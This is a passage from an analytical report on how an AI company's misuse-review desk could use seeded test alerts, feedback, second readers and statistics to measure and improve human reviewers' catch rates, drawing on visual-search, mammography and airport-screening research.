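Caruso and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis from July 2026. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and one in which 40% to 60% did. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the criterion c, the unit is the standard deviation of the participants' criteria, so a g of 1 does not mean that c changed by 1.

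When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion, which measures this threshold, was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The criterion shift was about 0.97 larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in experiments without feedback (0.08 to 1.86).

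Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the timing of feedback may matter because people learn how rare targets are without deliberate thought, and they cite evidence that delayed feedback disrupts this kind of learning.

The result for feedback is less certain than the overall effect of rarity. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and it was one of 24 such analyses, of which about one would look significant by chance. Experiments with feedback may also differ from those without it in other ways. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data, and smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts. Few of the experiments used targets as rare as real misuse on the example desk. The finding would be weak evidence by itself,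 but experiments that varied feedback directly found effects in the same direction.

### When harmless use starts to look like abuse

Withholding feedback altogether can lead to the opposite mistake. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes seven studies in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer. In the first, students judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some of the purplish dots blue.

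One of the studies is closer to misuse review because it used short written texts. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics committee and approve or reject 240 proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical, according to ratings from other people. For half of the students, that share later fell to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as giving people a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. The other students, for whom the share stayed the same, did not.

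A misuse reviewer could similarly start to mistake a pharmacology student's question for a plan to poison someone, and such mistakes could do a lot of harm because so many flags are harmless. If the cautious reviewer's criterion fell from 1 to 0.5, false escalations would rise from 122 to about 401.

Warnings may not prevent this. In the dot experiments, participants still widened the category of blue when Levari's group told them that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent and offered them money for it. They also widened it when the share of blue dots fell suddenly. A new reviewer sees a similar drop in misuse when moving from a training set that is half misuse to a queue that is almost all harmless.

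Levari's participants got no feedback on their judgements. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in both sessions the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. When blue dots became rare, people became less willing to call a dot blue if they were getting feedback, and more willing if they were not. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback session first did not widen the category in the later session without feedback.

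Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can observe about their own answers. Without feedback, people notice they are answering "yes" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are false reports, so they become stricter.

Cox, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, tested whether feedback has the same effect when people search for a target among other items. In his 2026 conference experiments, people looked for a T among Ls, with a target in 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. The 98 without it showed no reliable change in misses but made more false reports. These were two separate experiments, so another difference between the groups could have contributed.

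Trained people who get no feedback seem neither to adopt a stricter criterion nor to widen the category. Lyu and colleagues cite research by Growns and Kukucka in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches at low prevalence when they got feedback but showed neither effect without it. According to the meta-analysis, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found the same pattern in experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. But withholding feedback doesn't reliably prevent misses. In the study of mind wandering by Dewis and colleagues, participants got no feedback and still missed more targets when targets were rare.

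Reviewers who learn only the outcomes of the cases they escalate fall between these conditions, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such incomplete feedback are unknown. These reviewers hear about false escalations but never about misses, so they seem more likely to escalate too little than too much. The possibility that reviewers will broaden what they count as misuse is more serious when they get no feedback at all.

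Habits formed in practice can also carry over into later work. In Lyu's experiments, people who had just worked with rare targets and full feedback stayed strict about what they called a target in the next session, even without feedback. Trainers should therefore not mark every decision when new reviewers practise on a mostly harmless queue. Marking the misuse cases and an equal number of harmless look-alikes would show reviewers both the misuse they missed and the harmless cases they wrongly flagged.

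Seeds might also help keep reviewers' idea of misuse stable. People may judge each case against others they have seen recently, which would make an ambiguous case look worse when nothing truly bad has appeared for a while. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also included more extreme examples. An occasional severe seed could therefore remind reviewers what serious misuse looks like. The paper also reports that people widened their idea of an overweight body for women but not for men, so the effect may be stronger for some kinds of misuse than others.

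### Exaggerating how much reviewers miss

To make people think they miss more targets than they do, Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays without one. This raised detection but also false reports. Participants also earned and lost points for their answers, which may have contributed to the effect.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota left out the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). They asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancer in 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed one. Four times during the search, a third of the participants read that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. Another third read that they were missing about 16.5%, and the rest got no feedback. Everyone in a group saw the same figures, whatever their real performance.

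People who were told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback (by 1.63 standard deviations), but made more false reports (by 1.29). They became more willing to report a cancer (their criterion fell), but their ability to tell cancers from non-cancers (their sensitivity) did not change significantly. Flattering feedback changed neither misses nor false reports.

Kunar and colleagues then exaggerated both kinds of mistake in their feedback, hoping that people would make fewer of each. Twenty participants read that they were missing too many cancers and wrongly reporting cancer in 15% to 18% of healthy images, compared with a supposed norm of 5%. They made more false reports than the 20 people who got no feedback, by 1.03 standard deviations, and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. A manager who criticises reviewers for both kinds of error at once may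 not reduce either.

Suppose telling the cautious reviewer exaggerated miss rates lowered their criterion from 1 to 0.5. The reviewer would catch about 16 more real cases and escalate 278 more harmless flags, so the change would be worthwhile if a miss were at least 18 times as bad as a false escalation. Many review teams would accept that. But the false figures only move the criterion, so an honest instruction that moved it equally far would have the same effect.

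Lying to reviewers about individual flags, as Schwark's group did, would be much worse on a misuse desk than in a laboratory. Telling the cautious reviewer that 20% of their 9,877 correct dismissals were misses would mean describing about 1,975 innocent conversations as misuse. Reviewers would learn a false definition of misuse, and somebody might take action against the users.

An inflated average avoids that problem, but reviewers who compare notes would soon find out that it was false. Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback would keep working once people know it is unreliable. After that, reviewers might not believe a true warning either. A desk that uses seeded alerts doesn't need to take this risk, because it can show reviewers misses that really happened.

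Explaining why the work matters is another honest option. Kunar's group had 20 people read a neutral text about breast screening and another 20 read one that stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and urged them to search as well as they could. The second group missed fewer cancers, by 0.87 standard deviations, and did not make significantly more false reports. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people in a search for letters but not with mammograms. The participants were not professionals, and experienced reviewers who already know what is at stake may gain less from such a text.

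### Announcing the tests or keeping them secret

The argument for keeping seeded tests secret is that reviewers who don't know about them have no reason to look for them or to dismiss a shocking conversation as a test. Their test results may also better reflect how they ordinarily perform.

However, secrecy rules out most of the benefit of feedback, because the first message about a missed seed reveals that the desk plants them. Without such messages, the seeds may do little to raise the catch rate, as Wilkinson found with tones, although Becker's students improved even without feedback. Reviewers may also discover the seeds by accident, perhaps when a case they worried about vanishes from the system. They would then have good reason to wonder what else the company had hidden from them. Depending on the country, the law may also require the company to tell employees how it monitors them.

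Tests can still work when reviewers know about them. Chen and Howe's searchers knew about the planted targets and still reported more. But announcing the tests creates a problem at high seed rates. With 461 misuse seeds and 90 real cases, about five out of six conversations that contain serious misuse are tests. Reviewers who see the answers will work this out even if nobody tells them the rate. The manager should explain that a one-in-six chance of a real case is more than enough reason to escalate when a miss is much worse than a false escalation.

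The best compromise is probably to tell reviewers that seeds exist, why the desk uses them and who sees the results, but not which flags are seeds or when they will arrive.

### At once or in batches

Immediate feedback reaches reviewers while they still remember why they made the decision. It may also have a stronger effect on the criterion than batched feedback, although the meta-analysis has very little evidence on batches. Kunar's false summaries changed people's criterion after only a few messages, so batched information can influence them when it includes a surprising figure.

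Immediate answers can also make reviewers too confident in their other dismissals. If a message appears as soon as they dismiss a misuse seed, they may take the absence of a message to mean that a dismissal was correct. The cautious reviewer would get this false reassurance after all 36 real misses. They would also see no message after thousands of harmless flags, which would seem to confirm how rare misuse is. Airport screeners may misread a "not a test" message in a similar way. A report at the end of the shift avoids this because no dismissal gets an immediate message, so reviewers have no reason to treat its absence as confirmation.

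There is a strong reason to tell reviewers that an alert was a seed as soon as they escalate it. Someone who has just read a detailed plan to hurt a child should not go home believing that the child is real. The software has to stop an escalated seed anyway, so it can tell the reviewer at the same moment.

Reporting test results in batches makes mistakes easier to discuss. It also makes it harder for reviewers to work out what gives a seed away by comparing each one with the flags around it. But if the report comes only once a month, reviewers may no longer remember the conversation. A daily report seems a sensible compromise, although no experiment appears to have compared daily reports with immediate feedback in this kind of work.

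### Learning or discipline

Companies have some reason to attach consequences to the test results. A reviewer who dismisses flags without opening them puts people in danger, and a manager who knows about it must act. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

However, if reviewers could lose their jobs for missing a seed but faced no penalty for a false escalation, it would be in their interest to escalate almost everything. Their catch rate would look excellent, but the next team would get too many harmless cases. Penalising both mistakes would remove that incentive, but reviewers might then put more effort into spotting seeds or hide their doubts from colleagues. They would also have less reason to explain honestly why they dismissed a case, which is the information a trainer needs most.

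Luck makes individual penalties unfair as well. If ten reviewers share the example queue, each gets about 46 misuse seeds. The measured catch rates of two equally good reviewers who catch 60% on average would differ by more than ten percentage points about a third of the time.

Evidence on how planted tests affect employees' trust and stress is scarce. In the closest evidence, Kunar and colleagues asked people to rate their effort and motivation from 1 to 5 after their first experiment. People who had read that they were doing badly rated their effort at 3.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for those without feedback and 4.5 for those who had read that they were doing well. Their motivation ratings were 4.1, 4.3 and 4.8. The criticised group nevertheless took longer before deciding that an image was healthy. Discouraging people may therefore improve their catch rate for an hour, but an hour-long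 experiment with volunteers cannot show how months of criticism would affect employees who already read distressing material.

A desk should therefore use seed results for learning and deal with neglect separately. If the log shows that someone repeatedly dismissed long conversations without scrolling, the manager can act on that pattern, whether or not any of the flags were seeds. A reviewer who reads carefully but keeps missing one kind of misuse needs training first, and perhaps a different category of flags if the training doesn't help. Reviewers should know these rules before the first seed arrives.

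### A proposed schedule for the example desk

The schedule below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. It assumes that ten reviewers share the queue and each reads 50 items a day, so they need about 22 working days for the 10,089 flags, 461 misuse seeds and 461 look-alikes. Each reviewer would see about two misuse seeds and two look-alikes a day, but only about nine real cases over the 22 days.

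| Time | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| Before seeding starts | Why the desk plants seeds, who sees the results, how bad a miss is compared with a false escalation, and that suspecting a test is never a reason to dismiss a flag |
| Immediately after escalating a seed | That it was a test, and whether escalating it was right |
| At the end of each shift | The answer to every seed they dismissed that day, with the decisive messages highlighted and a short explanation |
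| Every week | What happened to the real flags they escalated, shown next to the misuse seeds they missed |
| Every month | The team's catch rate on misuse seeds and its false-escalation rate on look-alikes |

The daily report would be short, because a cautious reviewer misses a little less than one misuse seed a day. Besides the missed seeds, it would list any look-alikes the reviewer had dismissed correctly. It should include a note that the desk does not know whether the reviewer was right to dismiss the other flags, so that nobody assumes those dismissals were correct. Only the reviewer and a trainer should see individual results.

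The weekly report corrects the one-sided picture that reviewers get from investigations. In an average week, the cautious reviewer would learn that about one escalated flag was real and three were harmless, and would also see about four missed seeds. A report of the investigations alone would push the reviewer towards escalating less.

The manager should also check for unwanted effects by planting harmless look-alikes every month, keeping their difficulty about the same. If reviewers escalate a growing share of them, their idea of misuse may be widening, and the reports should give more space to harmless cases. A short anonymous survey before seeding starts and every three months afterwards would show whether reviewers trust the tests and how much strain the tests cause. To compare daily reports with immediate answers, the desk could switch each reviewer between the two from month to month,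 in random order.

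## Reading the results and acting on them

Seeds can be worth planting even if they don't keep reviewers alert, because a manager has few other ways to measure how much misuse reviewers miss. The cautious reviewer on the example desk (d′ = 2.5, c = 1) dismisses 9,913 flags, of which 36 are real cases. A colleague who rereads 500 of the dismissed flags at random will find about two real cases on average, and has a 16% chance of finding none.

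If the manager reread a sample of about 500 dismissed flags and found two real cases, the reviewer's catch rate would still be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of real cases among all the dismissed flags would run from about 5 to 143. Since the reviewer caught 54, the catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 92%. At ten minutes a flag, the rereading would take 83 hours. Reading 200 misuse seeds would take 33 hours, and if the reviewer caught 120 of them, the interval for the catch rate would be only 53% to 67%.

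Hospitals have the same difficulty, because a missed cancer is usually discovered only through a later scan or symptoms. In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips describe a 2013 study in which researchers added mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's ordinary screening for nine months, at a rate of about 1%. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

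### How many seeds a result needs

A catch rate based on a few seeds is imprecise too.

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

A manager needs about 200 seeds in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 690 per period.

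Under the proposed schedule, ten reviewers see 461 misuse seeds in 22 working days, which is enough to notice a ten-point fall for the whole team from one month to the next. One reviewer sees only about 46, so the same comparison for an individual would need at least four months of data in each period. The manager should decide in advance which comparisons matter, because checking ten categories of misuse every month gives a 40% chance each time of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed.

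These calculations assume that the answers are independent. But if ten reviewers judge versions of the same 46 conversations, the team's catch rate depends heavily on which 46 the manager chose, and an easier set next month would look like an improvement. So the mix of difficulty has to be the same in both periods.

### Judging individual reviewers

A set of scores is reliable if the differences between them mostly reflect real differences between people. Reliability runs from 0, when the differences are all due to luck, to 1, when none are due to luck. Researchers can estimate it by splitting each person's results in half and checking how closely the scores from the two halves agree.

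Hofer and Schwaninger correlated screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For cabin bags, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. For 74 screeners of hold luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The cabin images were so easy that most screeners found nearly all of them, so their hit rates differed little. The hold images were harder, and each threat always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so luck had less effect on the results.

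Buser and colleagues later found that cabin-bag scores can be reliable if each screener sees enough planted images. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. On average over eight half-years, each screener had to see 125 images to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The number needed grew as hit rates rose, and in the last half-year a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

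A formula called the Spearman–Brown prediction gives the reliability of a longer or shorter test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, fitted the airport's data well. The airport's test had a reliability of 0.7 with 125 images. If the airport's figures applied to the desk, the monthly score of a reviewer who judges 46 seeds a month would have a reliability of about 0.46, so more than half of the variation in one month's scores would be luck. Reaching 0.8 would take nearly five months of seeds, and reaching 0.9 would take more than ten.

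Luck alone can produce a convincing ranking of reviewers. If ten reviewers all have a true catch rate of 60%, the best and worst scores after 46 seeds each will typically be about 22 percentage points apart. A fairer estimate multiplies each reviewer's distance from the team average by the reliability of the scores. With a reliability of 0.46, the estimate for a reviewer who scores 45% in a team that averages 60% is 60 − 0.46 × 15, or about 53%.

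### When reviewers recognise the seeds

Planting more seeds makes a score more precise but does not correct bias. Buser and colleagues cite a 2021 report that screeners sometimes recognise planted images because they look artificial. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the misuse seeds and escalate all of those, but catch 60% of everything else. Their measured catch rate is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%

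If the reviewers had recognised none of the seeds a year earlier, their measured rate would have risen from 60% to 80% even though they caught no more real cases. The manager might wrongly credit a training course for the increase.

The manager can check for this by letting reviewers tick a box, after recording their decision, if they suspect an alert was a test. In this example, the catch rate on the unticked seeds would be 60%, close to the true rate. This only works if reviewers tick the box honestly and the seeds they recognise are no easier to judge than the others. An exaggerated threat may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to judge.

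### Comparing seed results with other evidence

One check is a blind re-review, in which a second person judges the same flags without seeing the first decisions. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* notes that its second readers could see the first reader's report, which may have influenced them.

The manager can find more misses by mainly rereading dismissed flags with high detector scores. If reviewers judge those flags as well as they judge the rest, the upper part of the ranked queue has about 1,016 dismissed flags, of which 28 are real. Rereading 500 of those 1,016 would turn up about 14 real cases instead of two. The sample should still include some low-scoring flags, because the other eight misses are among them.

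The second reader will miss cases too, but even if they miss many, the manager can use their findings to estimate the first reviewer's catch rate. The second reader rereads a representative sample of the whole queue, and the manager calculates how many of the real cases the second reader found the first reviewer had also escalated, as a share of the total found. The estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same cases.

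A small number of covert test cases can expose a badly inflated score. Suppose the catch rate estimated from seeds is 80%, but reviewers catch only 12 of the 20 covert cases that reach the queue. If the true rate were 80%, they would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

Confirmed incidents provide a third check. When the police, a victim or a later flag reveals serious misuse, the company can look up whether the detector had flagged the account before and what the reviewer decided. The company can't calculate a catch rate from these incidents, because much misuse is never discovered, but it can learn of kinds of misuse that none of the seeds contain.

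### Separating poor judgement from reluctance

Suppose the cautious reviewer catches 60% of misuse seeds and escalates 10.6% of the harmless look-alikes. The z values are 0.25 and −1.25, so d′ = 1.5 and c = 0.5. The same reviewer escalates only 1.2% of ordinary harmless flags, for which z is −2.25. Using these flags instead of the look-alikes gives d′ = 2.5 and c = 1.

Both results are correct because they compare misuse with different harmless cases. The look-alikes show how well the reviewer can tell misuse from the harmless cases most like it. The manager should use the ordinary flags to check the reviewer's criterion against the best one for the queue. The false-escalation rate on these flags is easy to estimate, because investigators identify the harmless escalations and almost all dismissed flags are harmless.

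A criterion of 1 is about right if a miss is ten times as bad as a false escalation, but much too high if a miss is 100 times as bad.

Estimating these measures precisely also takes a lot of data. The 95% confidence interval for a d′ of 1.5 is about 1.2 to 1.8 with 200 misuse seeds and 200 look-alikes, but about 0.6 to 2.4 with 20 of each.

A change in d′ does not always mean a change in skill. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, discuss evidence that another measure, d<sub>a</sub>, works better for such tasks when the frequency of targets changes. It allows the two bell curves to have different widths:

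d<sub>a</sub> = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-escalation rate)]

Here, s is the width of the curve for harmless items divided by the width of the curve for targets. The recommended value for baggage is about 0.6, which means threats vary more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look.

Suppose s is also 0.6 on the example desk, and a new instruction leads the cautious reviewer to escalate 10.6% of harmless flags instead of 1.2%. The catch rate would rise from 60% to 80%, and d′ would fall from 2.5 to 2.1, but d<sub>a</sub> would stay at 1.94 because the reviewer is as skilled as before. Nobody appears to have measured s for conversations. A desk could estimate it by asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each test case is, then calculating both rates at several cut-off points.

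### Choosing a remedy

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | Training, or better information about the case |
| Criterion too high | New instructions, different rewards and penalties, or more seeds |
| Catch rate falls during a shift | Breaks or a change of task |
| Reviewers escalate correctly, but nobody acts | A new decision rule for the next step |

If only some reviewers have low sensitivity, they probably need training. If the whole team does, the conversations may not contain enough information. The manager can test this by adding account histories to a random half of the test cases and seeing whether reviewers judge those cases more accurately.

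The easiest way to lower a reviewer's criterion for escalating is to give a written instruction, such as "Missing an attack plan is as bad as 100 false escalations." Changing the incentives may also work, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect. The manager should then measure both error rates again.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers noticed the threat, but the company did not call the police. Neither training nor breaks would fix a failure like this. The decision rule for such cases should name who decides, set a deadline and require a written reason for overruling a reviewer. Seeded alerts don't test this step, because the software stops them before they reach investigators. The company could instead have each decision-maker judge the same 50 practice cases separately and see where they disagree.

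### Breaks and rotation

According to CASRA, the European rule that limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images also requires a break from the images of at least ten minutes. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rotated between four checkpoint positions, so they could take this break by switching tasks.

Experiments have not found that this schedule improves detection. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes a 60-minute simulated baggage search in which one group of screeners took ten-minute breaks and another took none. Performance did not fall in either group, though the screeners who took breaks felt less distress. *Work design for airport security officers* also found no difference in performance between break schedules. In a trial with officers who screened bags remotely, summarised in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible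 if officers could stop early when they began to lose concentration.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly got better as they went on. The paper suggests this is because a mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays in view for as long as the reader needs, the images are more varied, and the readers care about the outcome. Misuse reviewers usually work in similar conditions, but a strict daily quota would take away some of their control over how long they spend on each case. This could matter, given the checkpoint study in which performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload.

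Breaks are still worth offering because reviewers read distressing material. Reviewers should be able to stop when they notice their attention slipping, but the manager shouldn't assume that more breaks will mean fewer misses. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% in the first half of a shift to 50% in the second takes about 390 misuse seeds in each half, which the proposed schedule would supply in less than two months. If the catch rate does fall, the manager could compare rest with a change of task, such as handling appeals.

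### A second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how the desk settles disagreements and whether the two reviewers miss the same cases. The table assumes that every reviewer has d′ = 2.5 and makes errors independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Real cases caught, of 90 | False escalations | Flags read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, c = 1 | 54 | 122 | 10,089 |
| One reviewer, c = 0.26 | 76 | 655 | 10,089 |
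| Two reviewers, c = 1, either can escalate | 76 | 243 | 20,178 |
| Two reviewers, c = 1, a third settles disagreements | 58 | 4 | about 20,460 |

When two reviewers read each alert and either can escalate it, they catch as many cases as one reviewer whose criterion is lowered to 0.26. This produces far fewer false escalations but takes twice the reading. Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements removes almost all the false escalations, but the three together catch only four more cases than a single reviewer.

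Differences in these rules may partly explain why studies of double reading in medicine disagree. HealthDay's *Double reporting valid for reducing error in diagnosis* describes a review of 41 studies in which a second reader generally helped doctors find more disease but led to more false positives. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis in which double reading found more cancers and reduced the number of women called back for further tests. They also cite a 2017 review of digital mammography that found no significant difference in cancers found or women called back.

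Laboratory results conflict as well. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues say the same experiments showed a small reduction in misses. They note that those participants could not correct slips, so they allowed corrections in their own study.

Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which showed cancer. People working alone missed 7.5% of the cancers, and pairs who searched together at one screen missed 2.5%. In a second version of the experiment, the pairs searched in separate rooms, and a cancer counted as found if either person reported it. Individuals missed 6.5% and pairs missed none. Searching together improved sensitivity, meaning that pairs were better at telling cancers from normal mammograms. Combining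 separate answers instead lowered the criterion, so less evidence was needed for a mammogram to be reported as showing cancer.

When participants had to look for several kinds of growth, individuals missed 17% of the cancers and pairs missed 4% to 8%. Pairs would have missed about 3% if the two people's errors had been independent, so some cancers were probably hard for both people to spot.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far misses are due to chance by showing people the same displays twice. On a scale where 0 means misses are pure chance and 1 means people always miss the same targets, the average was 0.20 for isolated targets and 0.30 for targets in a crowded cluster. At 0.25, two cautious reviewers would catch about 70 of the 90 real cases, instead of the 76 they would catch if misses were pure chance.

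A quicker option is to reread only the 1,016 dismissed flags in the upper part of the queue, which adds only a tenth more reading. If the second reviewer's errors were independent of the first's, this would find about 17 more real cases, with about 12 more false escalations. Rereading every flag would find about 22 more. A desk that can't reread every flag should start with these, and use a second reviewer who doesn't know that the first dismissed them.

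### Software that helps the reviewer

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to check. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a review of older programs, found only one relevant study of at least moderate quality. In that study of 28,204 women in Britain, one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without it found 7.06. The single reader recalled 3.9% of the women for further tests and the two readers recalled 3.4%, a difference of about 140 women. Both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers detected, but each missed some that the other found.

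Software can also make people less careful. Kunar and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which people relied too much on the software's marks and missed more cancers when the marks were wrong. In *Work design for airport security officers*, some participants could ask for cues that a bag might contain a threat, or for the threat's exact location. They detected threats no better than participants without this help, though the cues changed how readily they reported a threat.

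Misuse reviewers might get similar help from an AI model that summarises a long conversation or highlights the worrying messages. The model may be far more capable than the old mammography software, but its highlights could still lead a reviewer to skip everything else. If it is similar to the model behind the detector, it may also miss the same misuse. It is safer for the reviewer to record an opinion before seeing the model's output, and for a colleague to settle any disagreement.

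Before adopting such a tool, the desk should test it on seeds, with half the reviewers using it and half not. The test should include some seeds where the tool highlights a harmless passage or nothing at all, because an average over seeds it marks correctly would not show how much reviewers miss when it fails.

### What an outside assessor should ask to see

An assessor can't tell from a 90% catch rate alone whether the desk works well. The desk should be able to provide the following.

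- The number of misuse seeds behind the figure, with results by category and difficulty, confidence intervals and the number of different conversations
- False-escalation rates for look-alikes and for ordinary flags
- The share of seeds that reviewers suspected were tests, and the catch rate on the rest
- Results of blind re-review, including how staff chose the sample and who reread it
- Covert tests of the whole chain, with the step at which each failure happened
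- Earlier flags on accounts later involved in confirmed incidents, and what reviewers decided about them
- The number of flags that expired unread
- Cases in which a manager overruled a reviewer's recommendation, with the reasons
- Changes the company made because of these results, and measurements from before and after

The assessor should choose some of the records at random rather than accept the company's selection. The assessor could also plant 50 seeds as a further check. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the interval for the catch rate would be about 46% to 72%. That would be hard to reconcile with a claimed rate of 90% unless the assessor's seeds were much harder to catch than the company's.

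### A trial of seeding

A company with two review teams of ten could test whether seeding helps reviewers catch misuse outside the seeding programme. One team, chosen at random, would follow the proposed schedule of seeds, look-alikes and feedback, while the other would work without them. After 58 working days, the teams would swap.

In each period, outsiders would send the same 145 covert cases through both teams' queues. At 50 items a day, each team would read 29,000 items per period, so one in 200 would be a covert case. Reviewers would get no feedback on these cases until the trial ended, and the software would intercept any escalated cases before they reached investigators. Over both periods, the trial would collect 290 answers from reviewers with seeding and 290 from those without, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 71%, the rise calculated earlier for a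 desk with 101 seeds.

The swap lets the company compare each reviewer's results with and without seeds. Without it, the trial could not reliably detect an 11-point gain, however many covert cases it used, because reviewers differ. If their true catch rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, two teams of ten will often differ by four or five points because of who is in them. However, the team that starts with seeds may keep what it has learned after losing them, which would make seeding look less useful. The company should therefore also report the first period by itself.

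The covert cases and the seeds must be written by different people, and some covert cases should involve kinds of misuse that the seeds don't cover. Otherwise a higher catch rate might show only that reviewers had learned to recognise the desk's tests. A blind re-review of high-scoring flags that either team dismissed would add evidence from real cases.

The company should also compare the two teams' false escalations, real cases found per hour, and reported strain. Seeds and look-alikes would take up about 8% of the seeded team's reading, so that team could catch a larger share of the misuse it reads and still find fewer cases in total. If the catch rate rises but sensitivity does not, the company should run another period that replaces the seeds with an instruction to escalate more readily, which would take far less effort.
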